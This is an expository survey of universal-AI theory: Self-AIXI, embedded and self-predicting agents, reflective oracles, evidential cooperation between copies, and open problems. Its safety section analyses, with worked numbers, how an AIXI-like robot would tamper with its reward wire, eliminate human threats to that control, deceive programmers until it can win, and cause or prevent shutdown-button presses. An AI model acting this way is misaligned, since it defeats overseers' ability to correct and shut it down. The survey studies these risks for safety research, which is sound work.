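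The remaining gap is a condition that Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Roughly, the agent's self-model must not underestimate the agent's prospects much more after an untried action than after its usual actions. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a forum user called Diffractor, in which an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

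Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 0.5 per step, jumping in gives 0 for one step, swimming to the other island gives 1 per step from then on, and drowning gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, jumping and then swimming has value 0.9, so AIXI jumps. Self-AIXI has to predict what it would do in the water. If it assigns probability 0.3 to swimming, jumping has value only $0.9\times0.3=0.27$, so it stays at home. If it had jumped, it would have swum, because at that point swimming has value 1 and sinking has value 0. It never finds this out because it never enters the water, and its predictions about itself are accurate for as long as it stays on the island.

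In this example the self-model undervalues the agent's prospects by $0.9-0.5=0.4$ after staying and by $1-0.3=0.7$ after jumping. The condition requires the second shortfall to be less than $1/0.9\approx1.11$ times the first, but here it is 1.75 times the first. The convergence proof works because the condition forces the expected shortfall at each step to be less than some fixed fraction of the shortfall one step later. Since the shortfall can never exceed 1, it must shrink to zero. Wyeth objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion.

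Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses meet the condition, apart from some exotic ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* refutes this. With a suitably chosen universal machine, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never comes to act optimally by the standard of its own beliefs, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses. The same holds for an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead. Planning two steps ahead would get the swimmer across, but not if the crossing took ten correct strokes. An agent whose planning horizon grows without limit avoids the problem. Kim and Lee's 2026 guarantee for Self-AIXI also doesn't require the condition, presumably because steady random exploration would eventually lead the agent to enter the water.

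### Choosing an action for what it reveals

Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent that he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses one mixture over whole histories of actions and percepts, computed with a reflective oracle, and takes the action that has the highest expected reward when the agent treats the action as a piece of evidence:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\middle|\,h,a\right]$$

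Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the action. Wyeth calls his agent's rule action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction (AEDT with respect to rOSI). Like Self-AIXI, the agent chooses its present action and predicts its later ones.

Suppose the cleaning robot has not yet entered the room and considers two universes. In one, with weight 0.3, the room is clean and the robot would get a reward of 1 per step inside. In the other, with weight 0.7, the room is radioactive, and the robot predicts that its damaged controls would leave it with a reward of 0.2. The reward for staying outside is 0.5. The owners install bolder software in plants they know to be clean, so a robot in its position enters with probability 0.6 in the first universe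 and 0.2 in the second. The robot doesn't know which software it runs.

An agent that ignores what its own choice reveals values entering at

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.2=0.44$$

and stays outside. For Wyeth's agent, entering is evidence of bold software, and so of a clean room. The weights become proportional to $0.3\times0.6=0.18$ and $0.7\times0.2=0.14$, which gives the clean universe a probability of about 0.56. Entering is then worth $0.56\times1+0.44\times0.2\approx0.65$, and the agent goes in.

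Because Wyeth's agent predicts its own actions, it can allow for some damage to its controls without a separate repair. If it has learned that its hardware is completely out of control or only slightly noisy, it makes the best choice available. But it doesn't correct for hardware that always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI learns to select the opposite of the action it wants, while Wyeth's agent keeps selecting the action it wants to see in its history and gets the other one. Wyeth considers this acceptable because a decision theory is supposed to recommend an action for an agent that has control.

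Wyeth also found that it matters little whether the agent starts with one joint mixture or, like Self-AIXI, with separate mixtures for itself and its environment. With a reflective oracle, each model dominates the other up to a constant factor, because the product of the two separate mixtures is one of the joint mixture's hypotheses, and both halves of the joint mixture are among the separate hypotheses. So Self-AIXI can learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. The two models' predictions converge along the path the agent actually follows. But the constant factor can still affect whether the agent tries something new, as it does with a dogmatic prior.

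He tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own rule. He later added a note to the post saying that the proof is broken and that he doubts the theorem as stated. The proof fails for actions the agent never takes, because the agent can undervalue them, as the swimmer does.

### One model of agent and world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly from Google that includes Hutter, develops the same basic idea much further, though the team arrived at it independently. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that contains the agent, the rest of the world and any other agents, and gives the probability of every next action and percept. The agent updates its weights on these universes using its own actions as well as its percepts. It then either plans all its later actions or plans only the first few and, like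 Self-AIXI, predicts the rest.

The joint model matters when the agent's own policy is informative about the rest of the world. The paper calls this functional similarity. It arises when several agents are copies of one AI model, for instance, or when different agents have found the same solution to a problem. If $w(\lambda)$ is the prior weight of a universe that consists of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$, the degree of similarity is

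$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose a world contains two agents running the same program. The program takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the rest of the world takes 200. Described separately, one agent takes 1,000 bits and its environment, which includes the other agent, takes 1,200, for a total of 2,200. A joint description includes the program only once, plus perhaps 10 bits to specify that it is used twice, for a total of 1,210. The degree of similarity is the difference, about 990 bits.

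The standard bound on a Bayesian predictor's total error falls by the same amount, from 2,200 bits to 1,210. This is only an upper bound, and the paper gives cases of high similarity in which the joint and separate models make identical predictions. But the joint model never predicts worse on average, when universes are weighted by their prior. The paper also proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes links agent and environment to some degree, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

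### The reflective universal inductor

The agent's own universe has to be among its hypotheses, so the grain of truth problem returns. The paper solves it in two ways, with an ordinary reflective oracle and with a new oracle called the reflective universal inductor. An ordinary reflective oracle answers questions about any machine, while the new one only answers whether the universal mixture that the agent uses for prediction gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$ after a given history. The mixture is an average over machines that may query the oracle, so the oracle and the mixture have to be consistent with each other. The paper proves that a consistent pair exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, though it might not be unique.

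A program that tries to contradict the oracle behaves differently here, because it has only part of the weight. Suppose it has weight 0.1 after some history, and the other machines, with total weight 0.9, output 1 with probability 0.5 on average. The program queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 0.5, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 0 and the mixture's probability is 0.45. If the oracle answers no, the program outputs 1 and the probability is 0.55. Both answers are wrong, so the oracle must answer yes or no with equal chances, which makes the probability exactly 0.5. But if the other machines output 1 with probability 0.3, the mixture's probability is at most 0.37 whatever the program does, so the oracle always answers no without contradiction.

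| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | any machine with access to the oracle | the mixture over all such machines |
| Programs that run forever | the oracle assigns their missing probability to outputs | their missing probability stays missing |
| Queries | unlimited | each machine must fix a limit before each output bit |
| Planning | can cover the infinite future | finite and approximate |
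| Priors | agents may differ | all agents share one |

How programs that run forever are treated matters for the anvil problem. A program that prints nothing more once the anvil has landed is a natural hypothesis about the agent's death, and the paper suggests reading missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. The inductor keeps this hypothesis. With a reflective oracle, the oracle determines further percepts after the program stops printing, and these may include high rewards. An agent with a reflective oracle can still consider programs that print reward 0 forever, but it can't represent death as an end to its percepts.

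Planning exactly over the infinite future may take infinitely many oracle queries, so the limit on queries would exclude from the class any universe containing an agent that plans this way. The paper proves the grain of truth result for agents that plan a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate a small error. The number of steps may grow and the error may shrink as the game goes on. With a reflective oracle, the result also covers agents that plan over the infinite future.

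### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so both defect in any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. But an agent that knows it faces an exact copy of itself, and treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

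The paper also considers two copies who haven't been told that they are copies. They play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives some prior probability to the hypothesis that the other has exactly its own policy, and the rest to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $q$ be the current probability of the copy hypothesis. The other's cooperation is more probable by exactly $q$ conditional on the player's cooperation than conditional on the player's defection. The other's cooperation adds 2 to the player's payoff, and the player's own cooperation subtracts 1, so the player cooperates when $2q>1$.

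$q$ rises each round the two make the same move. The next table assumes that $q$ starts at 0.1. Its second column gives assumed prior weights for policies that defect for that many rounds in a row.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Weight of policies that would defect throughout | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | defect |
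| 2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | defect |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.43 | defect |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.58 | cooperate |

Both cooperate from the fifth round on. If the opponent is instead an unrelated program that always defects, the player gets 0 instead of 1 in the fifth round. This refutes the copy hypothesis, and the player defects from then on.

Even real copies are not guaranteed to cooperate. Suppose policies that never stop defecting against a defector have a total weight of 0.05. The copies then start to cooperate only if the initial probability of the copy hypothesis is above $0.05/1.05$, or about 0.048, and otherwise they defect forever.

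The paper argues that Occam's razor favours a high starting probability that the other player is a copy, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares the copy with only one of a great many alternatives. If saying "the other player is the same" takes 10 bits, the copy hypothesis gets about $2^{-10}$, or a thousandth, of the combined weight of all independent opponents. "Always defect" is also a very short program. Copies with a Solomonoff prior would therefore cooperate only if, roughly, "same as me" has a shorter description than "always defects" on the chosen universal machine.

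### Equilibria between similar agents

The Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player changes its policy, the other players' policies stay the same. The paper introduces two equilibrium concepts that do not make this assumption.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its beliefs, which jointly model its own policy and the others', and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. The paper proves that players come to play approximate equilibria of this kind if they know the repeated game, see each other's moves and have a grain of truth. If each player's beliefs treat its own policy as independent of the others', the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

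An embedded equilibrium also requires the players to share one distribution over the possible links between their policies, so that they agree on what would follow if one of them did something it never does. If all the players start from the same mixture, their play in a known repeated game approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation between copies in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an older concept, players follow signals from a shared device, and a player who ignores its signal still expects the others to follow theirs.

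The concepts constrain behaviour much less when the players don't know the rules of the game. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, the paper constructs dogmatic beliefs under which those policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium, so its convergence theorem for unknown games does not by itself rule out any deterministic behaviour.

In unknown games, a classical agent can cooperate because of a false belief. The paper describes an agent whose hypotheses include an environment that copies its moves. When it plays against its own copy, it may become convinced that its cooperation causes the copy to cooperate. This belief produces the same behaviour as the evidential agent's reasoning, so the two can't be told apart by any move in the game.

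### Objections to evidential reasoning

Defenders of causal decision theory object that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so defecting earns one more whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theorists reply that deterministic copies always make the same move, so one never defects while the other cooperates, and evidential copies earn 2 where causal copies earn 1. Causal theorists answer that this shows only that it is better to be built as a cooperator, and that an agent already facing the choice still does better by defecting. The two sides disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it considers an alternative, and no experiment with copies can settle that.

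The robot at the reactor room illustrates a different objection. Its choice doesn't make the room any cleaner, so if the room's safety isn't linked to the robot's software, treating the choice as evidence misleads it. Learning helps, because the robot discovers what the room is like once inside, and its actions give it less evidence the more accurately it predicts them. But had it believed that bold software goes with dangerous plants, it would have taken entering as evidence of danger, stayed out, and kept its false belief.

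As two copies settle into cooperation, each becomes almost certain that it will cooperate, so it has to judge defection by conditioning on something it considers nearly impossible. The paper handles this by taking a limit. Suppose that the agent's model gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Defecting then always implies that the other defects too, so cooperation is optimal. If the $\varepsilon$ instead goes to the case where the agent defects and the other cooperates, the expected payoff from defecting is 3, and cooperation is no longer optimal. Both models converge to certain mutual cooperation, so the players can't tell from what they observe which one is right, and whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on their beliefs about defection, which never happens.

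Wyeth raises a version of this worry when he asks what his agent would do after reading its own source code. The agent can't divide by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, but he considers it an open problem how the agent behaves when some of its own actions become extremely improbable. He has not studied how the agent plays against copies of itself, and expects that it would need a specially chosen cooperative oracle.

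*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also gives a practical reason for choosing evidential reasoning. Models that predict sequences of actions and observations estimate the conditional probabilities that evidential reasoning requires, but they don't easily support the interventions on which causal reasoning relies. This makes the evidential version convenient, but a causal theorist could accept that and still reject its advice. The paper leaves out functional decision theory, under which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure, wherever it runs, gave a different output, and describes the idea as hard to formalise for agents that make many decisions in sequence.

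## What do these results say about making AI systems safe?

Wyeth thinks the most direct way to understand real superintelligent systems is to analyse agents similar to AIXI. He argues that a superintelligence that reasons in a Bayesian way must pursue some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and start from a prior rich enough to cover the real world, which would give it much the same structure as AIXI. He accepts that AIXI is an imperfect model of an agent that is part of the world it acts in, but compares it to the Riemann integral, which mathematicians still learn before the more general Lebesgue integral.

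The argument depends heavily on the premise that a superintelligence would be Bayesian. A system that works by heuristics, or that pursues different goals in different situations, need not resemble AIXI.

MIRI's early case for this kind of theory did not depend on that premise. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that tests alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, because a powerful search finds solutions that nobody expected. In a 2002 experiment, for example, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

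Some AI safety researchers want an exact statement of the problem before anyone relies on a practical solution. Chess shows how this can help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program approximates.

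Solomonoff and Hutter did something similar for learning and acting, but only for an agent separate from its environment. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same for an agent that its environment computes. They also wanted to know how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor. The agent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. Reflective oracles appeared soon afterwards, and they let agents reason about others as capable as themselves, which is an easier case.

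### Seizing the reward signal

AIXI's reward arrives as part of its percept, so whatever produces the reward is part of the environment that AIXI learns to control. Suppose a supervisor presses a button when a robot works well, and the robot earns 0.8 per step. Everything the robot has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward follows the supervisor's judgement and the hypothesis that it follows the current in the wire from the button. These hypotheses make different predictions only if somebody tampers with the wire.

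Say the robot gives the wire hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and discounts by 0.99 per step. If it short-circuits the wire and that hypothesis is true, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If not, it loses one step's reward and goes back to work. Tampering is then worth

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.99\times0.8\approx0.85$$

against 0.8 for working, so the robot tampers. It would do so for any probability above about 4 per cent.

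Once the robot controls its reward, it has a reason to remove threats to that control. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that people will cut off the reward for good, the robot's position is worth about 0.50. Removing that threat raises the value to 1. Setting aside the problems of embedded agents, Wyeth expects that AIXI would probably take over its reward and then eliminate all threats to it, however distant. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose.

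If the robot loses all future reward after a failed attempt to tamper, it tampers only when the wire hypothesis has a probability above 80 per cent. But Soares and Fallenstein object that such punishment gives the agent a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it can win outright. In the example, the robot works as diligently as one that cares about the work until it finds a way to test the wire unobserved, and then the threshold falls back to 4 per cent.

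### Utility over histories, and over the world

One response is to replace the reward signal with a utility function $u$ that scores the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI in this way and proves that an optimal policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future cannot change the score much. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$ and never pressing it is worth 0, the agent should press it eventually but can always do better by waiting one more step.

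Such an agent resembles a reward maximiser, because we can rewrite a continuous utility function as a sum of rewards. After each percept, the agent's reward is any rise in the lowest utility that is still possible. This figure never falls, because new percepts only rule out futures, and by continuity the rises add up to the final utility (apart from a constant). No supervisor sends these rewards, so the agent has no reward channel to tamper with, but it still values only its own actions and percepts.

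For example, suppose $u$ counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows. Mining yields 10 diamonds with probability 0.9, for an expected utility of 9. Hanging a photograph of 100 diamonds in front of the camera gives a utility of 100.

Wyeth therefore considers utility functions that also take the true environment as an argument. The agent doesn't know the true environment, so it averages over its hypotheses:

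$$V^\pi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[u(h,\nu)\right]$$

The agent remembers hanging the photograph, and its likely hypotheses are programs in which no diamonds lie behind it. The photograph is now worth about 0, so the agent mines.

This only works if $u$ can find the diamonds inside a program, a problem Soares and Fallenstein call ontology identification. Even if "diamond" is defined exactly in terms of atoms, a program that simulates quantum physics may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to an atom. Kosoy gives the number of people who suffer from malaria as an example of something an agent might care about without observing it directly.

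Wyeth also points out that an environment is a probability rule, and that some of its random events may never affect what the agent sees. If a hidden coin toss decides whether a distant person suffers, the history and the environment are the same either way, so $u$ gives both outcomes the same score.

### Does silence mean death?

A program that stops printing percepts leaves some probability unassigned, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its designers interpret it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the probability that the agent dies. Under AIXI's usual convention, the agent receives reward 0 forever once percepts stop, so death has value 0.

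Death is worth 0 even if the designers shift all the rewards. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can press a switch that ends its percepts. It leaves the switch alone. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the robot receives −0.5 per step, so it presses the switch, which is still worth 0. When the probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value, and seeks it if rewards are negative.

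Practitioners see a similar effect in ordinary reinforcement learning when an episode can end early. An agent that receives a penalty at every step may learn to end the episode as soon as it can, even by losing.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward scale as a tripwire, so that an agent terminates itself on reaching a dangerous level of intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein pose a harder problem, the "shutdown problem", in which the agent should shut down when people press a button but have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. An agent with negative rewards has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by doing something alarming, while one with positive rewards has a reason to prevent it.

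Survival also changes what AIXI believes about death. Suppose one hypothesis gives the robot a 1 per cent chance of dying each time it crosses a road, and a second is identical except that crossing is safe. If both start with the same weight, the second is about 100 times as probable as the first once the robot has survived 459 crossings. Of 100 robots that really face the risk, about one survives that long, and that robot is almost certain that the road is safe. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death along its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk. Its estimate for actions it has not tried can stay high.

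*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* offers a different reading. A program may stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, in which case its stopping is no evidence about what happens next. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and plans for the worst case, whose value the Choquet integral calculates.

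The paper's example has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment stops before giving it. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| What the agent assumes after silence | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the lowest possible reward (here 1) | 1 | 4/3 |
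| Silence never happens (Solomonoff's rescaling) | 1 | 2 |

The agent that treats silence as death takes action 1, and the other two take action 2. If the designers add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the pessimistic agent's value for action 2 drops to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

One advantage of pessimism is that the agent's choices don't depend on where the zero is on the reward scale. When the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the lowest possible reward also falls by 1, so the robot with the switch still leaves it alone. Another advantage is that a program can approximate the pessimistic value from below whenever it can approximate the environment, the policy and a continuous, non-negative utility function from below. With negative rewards, the value under the death reading generally lacks this property. But Wyeth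 and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they suggest that a better-motivated way of rescaling the probabilities might exist.

Wyeth keeps a list of open problems in this area and has marked some as finished.

| Done or mostly done | Still open |
|---|---|
| Defining integrals over semimeasures | Extending Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging beliefs to semimeasures |
| Defining AIXI's value for general utility functions | Extending AIXI's convergence results to those functions |
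| Rewriting continuous utility functions as sums of rewards | Doing the same when utility can be negative or infinite |
| A convergence theorem for a class of random processes (martingales) under semimeasures | Utility functions that depend on the true environment, and how hard they are to compute |

He also asks whether an agent with a limited number of queries to a universal predictor would accidentally fool itself. It might choose a future that looks good in most environments but is bad in the real one. He would also like a version of AIXI whose utility function covers only histories that people can confidently judge, though he suspects the idea may be incoherent.

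### What unlimited computation hides

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embedded agency, but they see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improving itself. An agent that already computes the best action gains nothing from faster code. For a real AI system, whether to rewrite itself or build a successor may be its most important decision.

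In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a related criticism of reflective oracles. Agents with unlimited processing power know every consequence of their beliefs, a property called logical omniscience that real agents lack. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person can know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory doesn't account for that uncertainty, which an agent also faces when it predicts what a piece of software will do.

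Demski and Garrabrant explain why it is not enough for an agent to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and update them whenever it proves something. No computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so every hypothesis the agent holds is wrong somewhere, and its beliefs can swing back and forth forever. Garrabrant and others proposed logical induction in 2016 as an early remedy. It requires only that nobody can make unlimited money from the agent's beliefs by using bets that are quick to compute.

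Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI succeeds by updating on a list of hypotheses that contains the truth, while an agent smaller than its world has to solve problems of a different kind. Such an agent has to use rough models at several levels of detail, which may contradict one another. Unlike AIXI, it also has parts that could come into conflict, since a part that searches for solutions may develop goals of its own. Demski and Garrabrant accept the usual defence of AIXI, that a theoretical model doesn't have to run, and say that their own answers don't need to run either.

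AIXI's predictions remain useful even if the world is not computable, because dominance limits how much worse a Bayesian mixture can predict than any predictor in it, even if none of its hypotheses is true. This answers one common complaint about AIXI. No similar guarantee covers actions, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well when the true environment is not in its mixture.

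### What depends on the prior and the oracle

The choice of prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, and the choice of reflective oracle can decide which equilibrium a group of agents reaches. This limits what the theory can predict about a particular system. Even the argument about seizing rewards depends on the prior, since the robot tampers only if it gives the wire hypothesis a probability above 4 per cent, and a prior dogmatic about honest work would stop it from tampering. If we assume that an intelligent agent with a reasonable prior would learn how its reward reaches it, the conclusion rests on that assumption rather than on the theorem.

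This objection doesn't apply to some of the results. Martin and colleagues' theorems about avoiding and seeking death concern an agent that knows its environment, so they don't involve a prior. Their result that risky hypotheses lose weight relative to safe ones holds for any mixture that contains both. These results don't support a claim about superintelligence in general, but they apply to agents whose priors nobody has inspected.

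The shared oracle is another obstacle when there are several agents. Kosoy objects that if all the agents must use the same reflective oracle, someone has in effect coordinated their designs. Competing developers would have little reason to coordinate.

### Why Kosoy starts from AIXI and then leaves it

Kosoy shares Wyeth's view that safety requires a mathematical theory of agents. She argues that if an AI system lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has that aspect, its designers don't know why it does, and it is probably misaligned. She treats AIXI as a simplistic first model, and much of her research programme consists of repairing its defects.

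Her main complaint is that AIXI is optimal only on average over its own prior. She wants guarantees that hold in every environment of some class, as in statistical learning theory. Traps rule this out for the class of all computable environments, but excluding traps is not enough. Suppose a terminal pays a reward only after the agent enters a 30-bit password, and the agent can try again after a wrong attempt. The environment takes little more than 30 bits to describe. An agent that knows the password can collect the reward within about 30 steps, but one that doesn't needs about half a billion attempts on average. A short description therefore does not make an environment easy to learn, even when every mistake is reversible, and AIXI's simplicity weighting doesn't account for how hard an environment is to learn.

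Kosoy also rejects AIXI's measure of simplicity. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are short. AIXI instead measures the complexity of the rules that turn its actions into its percepts, which for a person would be rules for the colour at each point on the retina. She argues that AIXI-like agents therefore believe they occupy a privileged position in the universe.

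Finally, AIXI is a model of an ideal agent with a given goal, but a theory of safety must also include a way to identify which real systems are agents and what their goals are. Behaviour alone does not seem to determine this, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that policy. Kosoy still thinks the problem is solvable.

She wants to replace the prior over all programs with one that still covers a wide range of environments but lets an agent compute good actions in a reasonable time. She finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn with such a prior. Studying that possibility is a lower priority for her than her other lines of work.

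### Trained systems

Researchers have tested whether AIXI can be approximated by building small game-playing agents from this theory, but the results about reward, death and utility functions are theorems that have not been tested in experiments. The hard part of applying Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language-model agents is showing that these agents have a grain of truth, which the 2026 work assumes.

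Wyeth sees a closer connection in how developers build language-model agents. They train a system to predict text, sample its next action from the predictions, and then fine-tune it. The same approach with a universal predictor would repeatedly sample the next action from Solomonoff's prior. Wyeth calls this scheme ridiculous and expects it would not produce a competent agent by default, but lists proving this as an open problem.

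A predictor with no goals could still be dangerous. Hutter has suggested that someone with access to a universal predictor could ask it for the source code of the best agent of a given length.

Wyeth thinks Self-AIXI's method is a more promising way to turn a predictor into an agent. He has built working prototypes of self-predicting agents. One of his programs uses an approximation of the rescaled universal prior as its beliefs and learns to play simple games, though he says it lacks a theoretical justification.
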